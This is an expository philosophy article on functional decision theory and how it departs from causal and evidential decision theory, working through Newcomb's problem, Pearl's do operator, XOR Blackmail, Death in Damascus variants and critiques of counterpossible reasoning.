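# Functional decision theory and how it departs from Pearl's account of intervention

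## Newcomb's problem, two older decision theories and Pearl's do operator

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. It tells an agent to choose the output of her decision function that would give the highest expected utility, counting everything that depends on that output. Her decision function is the mathematical function, from beliefs, goals and observations to an act, that her reasoning computes. She compares outputs of this function, rather than comparing acts as in older theories, because other things in the world, such as an accurate forecast of her choice, may depend on the same function.

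Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two theories that philosophers mostly argue over, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Both were then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies decision theory to work out how future AI systems should choose. Soares also wrote a shorter account, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein.

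Functional decision theory (FDT) grew out of two earlier theories, both developed on the web forum LessWrong. In August 2009 Wei Dai, impatient that Yudkowsky had not published his own ideas, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai described an algorithm that knows its own source code and chooses its output by considering what would logically follow if the code returned one string rather than another. The algorithm never explicitly updates its probabilities on what it has observed, and the proposal later became known as updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky developed his side of the exchange into a long paper, *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), which represents the agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation inside a causal diagram. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the article with Levinstein, describes FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and the successor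 to timeless decision theory, which "made the mistake of conditioning on observations".

Academic philosophy has given FDT a mixed reception. A philosophy journal rejected *Functional Decision Theory*, and the referee, Wolfgang Schwarz, took the unusual step of publishing his complaints, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says there that he had recommended resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. But the *Journal of Philosophy* accepted a revised version of the article with Levinstein in November 2019 and printed it in May 2020.

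### Newcomb's problem and the evidential answer

EDT, CDT and FDT all tell an agent to maximize expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much she values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. Yudkowsky illustrates with ice cream. If vanilla is worth 5 to someone, chocolate 10 and nothing 0, then a 30% chance of vanilla (0.3 × 5 = 1.5) beats a 10% chance of chocolate (0.1 × 10 = 1). In symbols, for an act a and possible outcomes o:

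EU(a) = Σ P(o, supposing a) × U(o)

The words "supposing a" have a different meaning in each of the three theories. The difference doesn't matter in most everyday choices, but it does in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969.

An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor that forecasts choices like hers with 99% accuracy has already put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Nothing she does now will change what is in the box. Dollars stand for utility throughout.

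| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT says to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on learning that you perform it. "Supposing a" then means ordinary conditional probability, the same operation by which one learns from any piece of news. News that the agent one-boxes makes it 99% likely that box B is full, and news that she two-boxes makes it 1% likely:

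- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the first figure as $999,000 in their passage on EDT. They give it correctly a few pages later, where the same sum comes up for FDT.)

The calculation assumes that the agent initially gives each act a nonzero probability. If she is certain that she will two-box, one-boxing has probability zero, and the usual formula for probabilities conditional on one-boxing divides by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such an agent must do whatever she was certain she would do. Schwarz objects that many philosophers deny that these conditional probabilities are undefined, and that even if they were, it would not follow that EDT recommends two-boxing.

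### Observing a variable and setting it

Under CDT, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Applying this rule requires a way to determine what an act would change and what it would leave alone. Philosophers have proposed several. Yudkowsky and Soares use computer scientist Judea Pearl's, partly because it is easy to formalize, and they point out that any version of CDT that treats the prediction as causally independent of the act gives the same answer.

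Pearl's basic object is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Yudkowsky's introduction to it uses a sidewalk. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on; rain and sprinkler both affect whether the sidewalk is wet; wetness affects whether it is slippery. The graph lets one write the probability of any complete state of affairs as a product with one factor per variable:

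p(season) × p(rain | season) × p(sprinkler | season) × p(wet | rain, sprinkler) × p(slippery | wet)

Someone who sees a wet sidewalk should think rain more likely than before, but someone who wets the sidewalk by emptying a bucket over it should not. The arrows record this difference, but the probabilities alone do not, since evidence runs both ways along an arrow: rain is a sign of a wet sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is a sign of rain. To represent the bucket, Pearl deletes the factor p(wet | rain, sprinkler), fixes the variable at "wet", and keeps all the other factors. The sidewalk becomes more likely to be slippery, while the probability of rain does not change.

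The do operator sets a variable to a value, updates only the variables downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. One can picture this as cutting every arrow into that variable in the causal graph, so that its usual causes no longer affect it.

In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition (to take one box or two) has arrows to her act and to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of box B. Her act and the contents both have arrows to the outcome, which determines V, the value she receives. Her act and the contents are correlated because both depend on her predisposition, but no path of arrows leads from the act to the contents.

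Take do(ACT = onebox). The operation first sets the act to one-boxing and cuts the arrow from the predisposition. It then follows the arrows leading out of the act. The first stop is the outcome, which it recalculates from the new act and whatever was already in box B; the next is V. There the arrows run out. The predisposition, the prediction and the box all lie elsewhere in the graph, so their probabilities stay as they were. Write p for the agent's probability that box B is full. It is p under do(ACT = onebox), and it is the same p under do(ACT = twobox):

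- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000 whatever p is. The general rule, where P is the agent's probabilities, G her causal graph and x what she has observed, is

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Here E is the expected value, and "argmax over a" means the act a that makes it largest. EDT's rule is the same formula with ACT = a in place of do(ACT = a). Both rules condition on the observation x in the ordinary way. In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing that bears on box B, so conditioning on x changes nothing.

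A CDT agent who understands her own theory knows that she will two-box and expects the predictor to have foreseen it, so her p is about 0.01. She therefore values two-boxing at $11,000, as EDT does. The two theories disagree only about one-boxing, which she values at $10,000 and EDT values at $990,000. Her figure is lower because her p does not change when she imagines acting differently. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, state the general contrast: for factors that the act does not causally affect, EDT uses their probability given the act, while CDT uses their unconditional probability.

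The right answer is still disputed. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) calls Newcomb's problem far more controversial than the medical cases that philosophers usually discuss alongside it. EDT has traditionally looked weakest in those medical cases.

### The medical cases and the termite letter

In the best known of them, the smoking lesion problem, an arterial lesion causes people to love smoking and nearly always gives them fatal cancer. Smoking itself does no harm. Since smokers tend to have the lesion, smoking would be evidence that an agent has it, so EDT seems to recommend that an agent who enjoys smoking abstain, although abstaining cannot protect her. CDT recommends that she smoke. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) reports apparently universal agreement that CDT is right here, at least when the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to,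 and tries to extend that judgement, step by step, to support two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz notes that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have defended EDT by arguing, convincingly in his view, that a medical case would have to be highly unusual for EDT to give the wrong verdict. One reason is that if the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the agent can notice the desire, and her choice then gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this, and add that if everyone in the agent's population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation she worries about would not exist. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it.

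Their case against EDT rests instead on XOR Blackmail, which they credit to Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, forecasts what she would do if she received a certain letter, and sends it only if exactly one of these is true: the house is sound and she will pay the predictor $1,000, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this. (XOR, short for "exclusive or", means "exactly one of the two".) For simplicity, we assume that the predictor never errs.

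| | House sound | House has termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | letter arrives | no letter |
| She would refuse | no letter | letter arrives |

Once the letter has come, EDT requires her to condition on her act. If she conditions on paying, she infers that the house is sound and expects to lose $1,000. If she conditions on refusing, she infers termites and expects to lose $1,000,000, so she pays. The do operator gives a different result because her act has no effect on whether the house has termites. Let t be her probability of termites now that she holds the letter. Under do(ACT = pay) she expects to lose $1,000,000t + $1,000, and under do(ACT = refuse) she expects to lose $1,000,000t. Refusing is better by $1,000 whatever t is, by the same algebra that made taking two boxes better in Newcomb's problem.

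CDT is right to refuse, as a comparison of payers and refusers shows. Suppose a hundred people would pay and a hundred would refuse, and ten houses in each group have termites. The payers receive ninety letters and hand over $90,000, while the refusers receive ten letters and hand over nothing. Paying changes who receives a letter but has no effect on who has termites, which is why *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls the correlation between payment and a house without termites spurious.

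The tickle defence does not help here. Even an agent with perfect knowledge of her own desires finds that, given the letter, paying goes with a sound house, because the predictor's rule guarantees it. An evidentialist can reply with the theory's basic idea, that to find out how well things would go if I paid, I should look at the cases where I pay. The house is indeed sound in all of those where a letter came. But the payers' extra $90,000 bought them nothing, so paying seems to me a clear case of managing the news.

 

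In 1981, David Lewis used Newcomb's problem to charge EDT with "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the charge but think he chose the wrong example. One-boxing is too controversial to show that a theory is irrational, and FDT also recommends it, for reasons unrelated to news. They accept that XOR Blackmail supports the charge but prefer a case without an exotic predictor.

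In their case, captors flip a fair coin. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and green with 90% probability if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors wipe his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw red. Suppose he now sees red. If he is someone who does not pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, he may have rigged this light himself, so red is weaker evidence of tails, and the probability falls to about 0.867. (These figures come from a version in which the lights also vary in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason after memory loss.) John cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so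 according to EDT he should pay. But paying does not affect the coin, so people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't.

Levinstein also co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* and so is not a neutral party, but the arithmetic does not depend on sympathy for FDT. The criticism is of EDT in its classic form, and Isaacs and Levinstein allow that adding a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change the answer. Ratifiability means, roughly, that a choice should still look best once the agent is confident of making it.

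A CDT agent refuses to pay the termite predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with her choice but distrust the reasoning behind it. Suppose her house has termites and, after she refuses, someone asks what would have happened if she had paid. Following the do operator, she answers that the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there and she would be another $1,000 poorer. But this predictor makes no mistakes, and it would have had to make one to send the letter to a payer whose house has termites. FDT keeps Pearl's operator but applies it to the decision function instead of the act, so an FDT agent refuses to pay here and takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

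## Intervening on the decision function instead of the act

To apply the do operator to her decision function, an agent needs to know what else would be different if the function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation between a function and what would vary with its output subjunctive dependence. Two processes subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it, so both would be different if its output were.

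The main illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, although no signal passes between them and they may differ in design. The match does not require a shared history. Any two calculators on Earth can be traced back to many of the same events, but calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by humans and by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently, would agree just as well. Occasional malfunctions weaken the dependence between the outputs without removing it, and so do a predictor's occasional mistakes.

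Causal dependence is a special case. Suppose a scribe in Paris copies down whatever her calculator displays. The display causes what she writes, and if it had been different, she would have written something different. Coincidence is not dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

A CDT agent imagines a different act and lets its effects change too. An FDT agent instead imagines a different output of her decision function and lets whatever subjunctively depends on that output change. Both hold everything else fixed.

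### The equation

CDT's rule from the previous section and FDT's rule look like this side by side:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

On the left of the second line, FDT(P, G, x) is the act that the theory recommends. On the right, it names the variable that stands for the output of the agent's decision function in her own model of the world.

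FDT keeps Pearl's graph and do operator, and it still maximizes expected utility. But the node that the agent sets represents a mathematical fact about her decision function, rather than a physical fact about what her body does, as in CDT. The graph must therefore include logical arrows, which run from a function to the things in the world that compute it, as well as causal ones. Her probabilities must also cover mathematics. For example, they include a variable for 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336. FDT also drops the condition OBS = x, because the observation x now determines which variable she sets. A later section covers the large consequences of this change.

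Yudkowsky and Soares originally wanted a different operator, which they call "true". It would take any logical sentence and revise the agent's probabilities to represent a world in which that sentence held. The agent could then apply it to "my function outputs a" for each act a, without needing a graph. But her function has only one output, so all but one of these sentences are logically false, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of such counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares could not say how to define the operator, so they used do instead and gave the agent a graph that already contains the logical dependencies, much as a CDT agent starts with a graph of the causal ones. The equation does not specify how to construct this graph.

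The definition's apparent circularity is harmless. The agent's model contains a variable whose name refers to that model, but she can have a variable for her function's output without knowing its value, just as one can write "the millionth digit of pi" without knowing the digit. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to construct data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. Programmers use the same technique, called quining, to write programs that print their own source code.

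### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion by intervention

In FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem, the decision function replaces the agent's predisposition in CDT's graph. One arrow runs from the function to her act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in box B. Setting the function to "one box" makes her take one box and gives box B a 99% chance of being full. Setting it to "two boxes" makes her take both and reduces that chance to 1%. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same figures that EDT reaches by conditioning. Because the FDT agent intervenes instead, the result doesn't depend on how likely she previously thought she was to take one box, and she avoids the problem of conditioning on acts of probability zero.

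She can work all this out, so she is 99% sure that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should still leave the extra $1,000, because to imagine herself taking both boxes, she has to imagine her function giving a different output, and then the predictor would have forecast differently. She does not think that her choice sends a signal into the past.

An FDT agent one-boxes only if the prediction depends on her decision function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a case in which it does not. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor bases its prediction only on eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because no output of her function would change her eye colour.

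At the other extreme, where the predictor is almost perfect, CDT may recommend taking one box. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation is conscious too, and the participant cannot tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so CDT recommends taking one box. If this is right, FDT and CDT disagree only when the predictor tracks her reasoning without running a conscious copy of it, and such a predictor will make a fair number of mistakes.

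*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* criticizes the article by Levinstein and Soares for calling EDT right and CDT wrong in Newcomb cases without any formal standard of success. It proposes judging a theory by the average result if a policy-maker could make everyone follow it. Making people two-box gains each of them the $1,000 in box A, but costs them on average $1,000,000 times the resulting increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. A two-boxing theory therefore comes out ahead only if that increase is below 0.001, which favours one-boxing for almost any predictor who responds to how people decide. But a causal theorist can agree that people should learn to one-box and still deny that one-boxing is rational once the boxes are in place.

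In the smoking lesion problem, an arrow runs from the decision function to the act, but no arrow runs from the decision function to the cancer, so the FDT agent smokes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem must also refrain from smoking, since the two problems have the same structure. They do have the same structure for CDT, which can use one causal graph for both by changing the labels, but FDT needs a different graph for each.

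To let the lesion influence an agent who follows FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it changes her desires. With the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and without it at −$1. She could thus be running either of two decision functions, and she cannot tell which. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and her chance of it is 1% with the lesion and 99% without. Let p be her probability of having the lesion, and q her probability that she would smoke if she lacked it. The function that she runs if she has the lesion compares:

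- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Smoking is better by p × $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would drop the problem partly because an agent who does not know her own desires is an odd subject for a theory of choice.

A simpler argument that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ comes from Yudkowsky's earlier work. Before the prediction is made, a CDT agent will sign a binding contract to take one box. But she will refuse a binding contract not to smoke, since signing would not improve her chance of survival. So CDT itself distinguishes between the problems at that stage. Its defenders can explain this by pointing out that an early contract causes the prediction, while a choice made afterwards does not.

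### Death in Damascus and the random coin

Because philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, *Cheating Death in Damascus* looks for cases in which CDT's answer is more clearly wrong. It starts with a story that Gibbard and Harper made into a decision problem. Death meets an agent in Damascus and tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000, and she dies if she and Death are in the same city. Death predicts her perfectly, and he chose his city yesterday and cannot change it.

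| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | $0 | $1,000 |
| She flees | $999 | −$1 |

Neither act affects where Death is, but her expectations about her own choice are evidence of where he is. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she is also 90% sure that Death is in Damascus, so under CDT, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. As fleeing starts to look better, she grows more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo, which makes staying look better again.

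James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, proposed in 2012 that she should keep adjusting her confidence that she will stay until the two acts are equally attractive. If s is her probability of staying, this happens when $1,000 × (1 − s) = $1,000 × s − $1, so s = 0.5005. On Joyce's view, she may then do either. Death has foreseen whatever breaks the tie, so almost half the time she pays a dollar to flee to Aleppo and dies there anyway.

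For an FDT agent, Death's location depends on the output of her decision function. If the output is "stay", she dies in Damascus and gets $0. If it is "flee", she dies in Aleppo and gets −$1, so she stays.

"Dicing with Death", a 2014 article by Arif Ahmed, describes a version in which more than a dollar is at stake. Fleeing is now free, but for $1 the agent can buy a truly random coin and flip it to pick the city. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. CDT values the coin at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. A CDT agent's probabilities for Death's two possible locations add up to 1, so at least one of staying and fleeing always looks worth $500 or more to her, and she never buys the coin. Yet she knows that she will certainly die without it and has an even chance of living with it. An FDT agent compares $499 with $0 and buys the coin, as does an EDT agent.

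Most causal theorists, according to Schwarz, would deny that CDT gets this case wrong. His own reply, also called *Dicing with death*, starts from the fact that a CDT agent who cannot settle on either city needs something to break the tie. That something will look random to her, and if Death cannot foresee it either, she has a random coin for free. The average results then depend on what Death can foresee. With life worth $1,000 and the coin costing $1, they are:

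| Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500 | $499 |
| The coin only | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break only | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

In Ahmed's case, where Death can foresee only the tie-break, Schwarz doubts that CDT leaves the agent wavering between the cities. If she knows she is wavering, she knows Death will find her, and any definite choice looks better than that. But once she is certain of any choice, including buying the coin, a different one looks better. No choice and no state of indecision is stable, which he admits is "a little awkward". He suggests that decision theory may give no answer here, or that it needs an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. By the measure he considers, buying the coin is the best of these options, so his repair brings CDT closer to the answer its critics wanted.

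He also questions the intuition behind the case. Suppose she would lose both arms by tossing the coin. If she were confident of tossing it, she would think that Death had chosen a city without knowing how the coin would land. Going straight to Aleppo would then seem to give her a fair chance of surviving with her arms intact. This reasoning holds Death's forecast fixed while she changes her mind, and FDT and CDT disagree about whether she may do that.

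Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, defends CDT by doubting that the story is coherent, because it is unclear how Death could foresee a choice that the agent herself cannot. Lu argues that records of her past behaviour would not help, because she has never been in this situation before, and that a simulation of her deliberation would end as the deliberation does, evenly split between the cities. The simulation argument is weak because the tie-break may look random to her and still have causes, which a good enough simulation would include.

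Lu also uses a football example, in which a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles and face. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar. She should clearly use it, and CDT implies this too, because the gadget deprives the goalkeeper of the information he relies on. Now suppose that he picks a side as soon as she walks onto the pitch, closes his eyes, and still saves 99%. Lu's intuition is that the gadget would now only give her a scar. But if the 99% applies to kickers who don't use it, she will score 1% of the time without it and 50% of the time with it. Anyone who shares the intuition probably doesn't quite believe the goalkeeper's record. Lu accepts that a CDT agent would do badly if Ahmed's problem were genuine and she had no free way to randomize, but blames the situation rather than the theory.

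Causal theorists have not agreed on a solution. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon defends CDT against related cases but calls the right response to pure instability an open problem.

### Death on Olympus and the argument from dominance

*Cheating Death in Damascus* allows that some version of CDT might buy the coin. Its next case, Death on Olympus, does not depend on how deliberation ends. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, or $500 after paying for the climb.

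| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

In every column, climbing is worse than either alternative. One act causally dominates another when it does at least as well in every state of the world outside the agent's causal control, and better in some. Both cities dominate Olympus in this sense, so every standard version of CDT forbids climbing. But Death will be wherever she goes, so only the cells on the diagonal can occur. An FDT agent compares their payoffs of $0, $0 and $500, and climbs.

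The case rules out replies that depend on indecision, but it is more closely tied to Newcomb's problem than it looks. In Newcomb's problem, too, people who choose the dominated act do better. *Tournament Decision Theory* reports that most decision theorists now favour two-boxing, and that CDT's advice in such problems is a major part of its appeal to those who accept it. Someone who takes both boxes because of dominance can refuse to climb for the same reason.

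Yudkowsky and Soares deny that dominance is a neutral test. The argument for taking both boxes compares the acts while holding the contents of box B fixed, and so changes the agent's act without changing the output of her decision function. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They would rather hold fixed the link between act and prediction. Sorting the results of Newcomb's problem that way gives a different table:

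| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

They conclude that an FDT agent never takes an act that is dominated in FDT's sense. But neither row of this table dominates the other. One-boxing pays more on average because the predictor is usually right, and it would dominate only if she were never wrong. With a fallible predictor, FDT's "dominance" is therefore just a comparison of expected utilities.

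They are still right that which act dominates depends on how one divides up the possibilities, but causal theorists have a principled reason for their division. Lu explains that a state of the world should be something outside the agent's control. The contents of the box meet this condition, but whether the predictor was right does not, because the prediction has already been made and the agent can now act so as to make it right or wrong. This argument settles the matter only for those who think that all control is causal, which FDT denies.

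Schwarz also rejects the comparison with the calculator. He says that when a CDT agent who will take both boxes considers taking one, she imagines a world in which her decision function outputs "one box" and she acts on it. That world is possible because the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, and this would be one of them. This is a good answer for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. It works less well for Death, who by stipulation never errs, because a CDT agent who hopes to escape him has to imagine that he erred.

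### Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion

Andy Egan's Psychopath Button (2007) is harder to draw as a graph. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them but would much rather live among them than die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. A CDT agent who follows Joyce's procedure becomes nearly certain that she won't press it.

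FDT's recommendation depends on what makes someone a psychopath. *Cheating Death in Damascus* suggests that being a psychopath is a matter of how a person would act in various circumstances, which her decision function determines. An arrow then runs from the function to psychopathy. If she pressed, she would be a psychopath, so she never presses. This holds even if psychopaths are born that way, since the arrow is logical, not causal. The article concedes that one could also treat psychopathy as a condition that bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her acts directly.

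It treats Joyce's Murder Lesion in that second way. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot. Killing him is worth 10 to her, missing him costs 30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A CDT agent reaches equilibrium when she is 25% confident that she has the lesion, because 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0. If nearly everyone who shot had the lesion and nearly everyone who abstained lacked it, she would still shoot about a quarter of the time, and lose 7.5 on average. (The article gives a quarter as her chance of shooting however strong the correlation is, but at the stated rates it is about 32%.)

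A brain lesion cannot change what a fixed function outputs for given inputs, so FDT's graph cannot have an arrow from the lesion to the decision function. The lesion must affect the act by some other route, which Joyce's description of the problem does not specify. *Cheating Death in Damascus* works out a version in which everyone is born with a tendency either to shoot or to abstain. This tendency sometimes overrides deliberation, and it does so equally often in both groups. So when deliberation controls the act, the chance of having the lesion is still 20%. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and the FDT agent shoots.

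The article admits that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and attributes this to factors outside FDT's control. Causal theorists explain why two-boxers end up poorer in much the same way. A defender of FDT can reply that the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's decision function and the lesion does not, but she needs good reasons for drawing the arrows in her graph that way.

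## How to tell what depends on the decision function

FDT's recommendations depend on which arrows its graph contains, and Pearl's methods find only causal ones. A researcher can learn whether a sprinkler wets the sidewalk by turning it on at random times and checking the sidewalk. But nobody can make a decision function give a different output for the same input and see what else changes, because logic fixes its output, just as it fixes the sum of 6288 and 1048.

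When an FDT agent who will take one box considers taking two, she relies on counterpossibles, which are conditionals about what would be true if something impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of them. Pearl showed how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has shown how to infer logical structure. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT and do not know whether Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar.

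Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. But mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent who has worked out that she will take one box must still evaluate taking two, which she knows her function does not output. Yudkowsky and Soares also remark that if Fermat's last theorem were false, one would expect elliptic curves to have different properties. This is closer to what the agent needs, because mathematicians know that the theorem is true. But its known proof connects it to elliptic curves, which helps them judge what would change if the theorem were false.

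They also suggest that the agent's task may be easier than counterpossible reasoning in general. She only needs to know how a prediction would differ if her function's output were different, and people have some ability to notice when others are predicting them.

### Choosing among other functions

An agent might try to avoid the impossible supposition by asking "What if I used a different function?" instead of "What if my function had a different output?" Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, that does this. An FDT′ agent goes through a set of other functions, works out how much utility she would get by using each, and copies the best. The function she actually runs, d, carries out this search and is not in the set.

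In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the output of the agent's decision function, d. If the agent imagines using a one-boxing function but holds the forecast fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more, as it does under CDT. To make the forecast change too, she must imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if it behaved like the new function. She is then again supposing that d has an output it cannot have.

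The argument against FDT′ assumes that the predictor would still have been studying d. But the agent could have used a one-boxing function all along, in which case a predictor who examined her would have found that function instead. The argument therefore doesn't rule out supposing that the agent had a different function, as Schwarz and others have suggested.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz compares FDT's suppositions to proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives an absurdity. In such proofs, mathematicians accept "if P were so, Q would be so" whenever Q follows from P, however absurd Q is. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By this standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, but it would also contain $1,000,000 and a round square. An agent could not calculate expected utilities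 from such conditionals.

Many philosophers accept the premise. Standard theories say, roughly, that "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true by default. Kocurek, in the survey *Counterpossibles*, presents this as a puzzle for those theories. Williamson, in an article also called *Counterpossibles*, defends the standard view and attributes the impression that some such conditionals are false to a fallible rule of thumb.

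The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rest on mathematics, he imagines a world with no atoms and nothing of value. Imagining such a world doesn't help someone choose between boxes.

Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities would remain coherent under the supposition. The agent would presumably still be certain of elementary arithmetic, since she couldn't calculate anything without it. But some of these elementary facts entail that the supposition is false, so she would be certain of the facts without being certain of what follows from them, which the laws of probability forbid.

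This bears on whether FDT can use a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. Such theorems support a decision theory without relying on intuitions about particular cases. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theorem in Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) applies to FDT, because it leaves open how an agent should imagine the results of her options. Schwarz replies that the theorem does restrict this. When an agent supposes an act, her probabilities must stay coherent and she must accept, within the supposition, that she performs the act. FDT violates the second condition in blackmail cases. If an FDT agent supposes that FDT recommends refusing to pay, she concludes that she would probably never have received the threat, and so would have had nothing to refuse. Schwarz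 would not much mind if FDT had no representation theorem, but he objects to the claim that Joyce's applies to it.

Abram Demski, who defends FDT, answers many of these points in comments on MacAskill's critique. On coherence, Demski cites logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. Demski concedes that it has so far produced only a kind of evidential conditional, which is closer to EDT.

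*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a blog post that restates and extends the case against FDT, shows why that is not enough. Suppose a gene is correlated with two-boxing, and the predictor looks only at the gene. An agent who learned that her function outputs "one box" would think that she probably lacked the gene and that box B was probably full. A theory that used these conditional probabilities would recommend one-boxing, although no output of her function could change her genes. Counting only the effects on other algorithms does not solve the problem. Imagine an algorithm that checks people for the smoking lesion, then harms the health of those who have it and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent's output is evidence about that algorithm's output, so the theory would recommend that she not smoke, which is the advice FDT was supposed to avoid.

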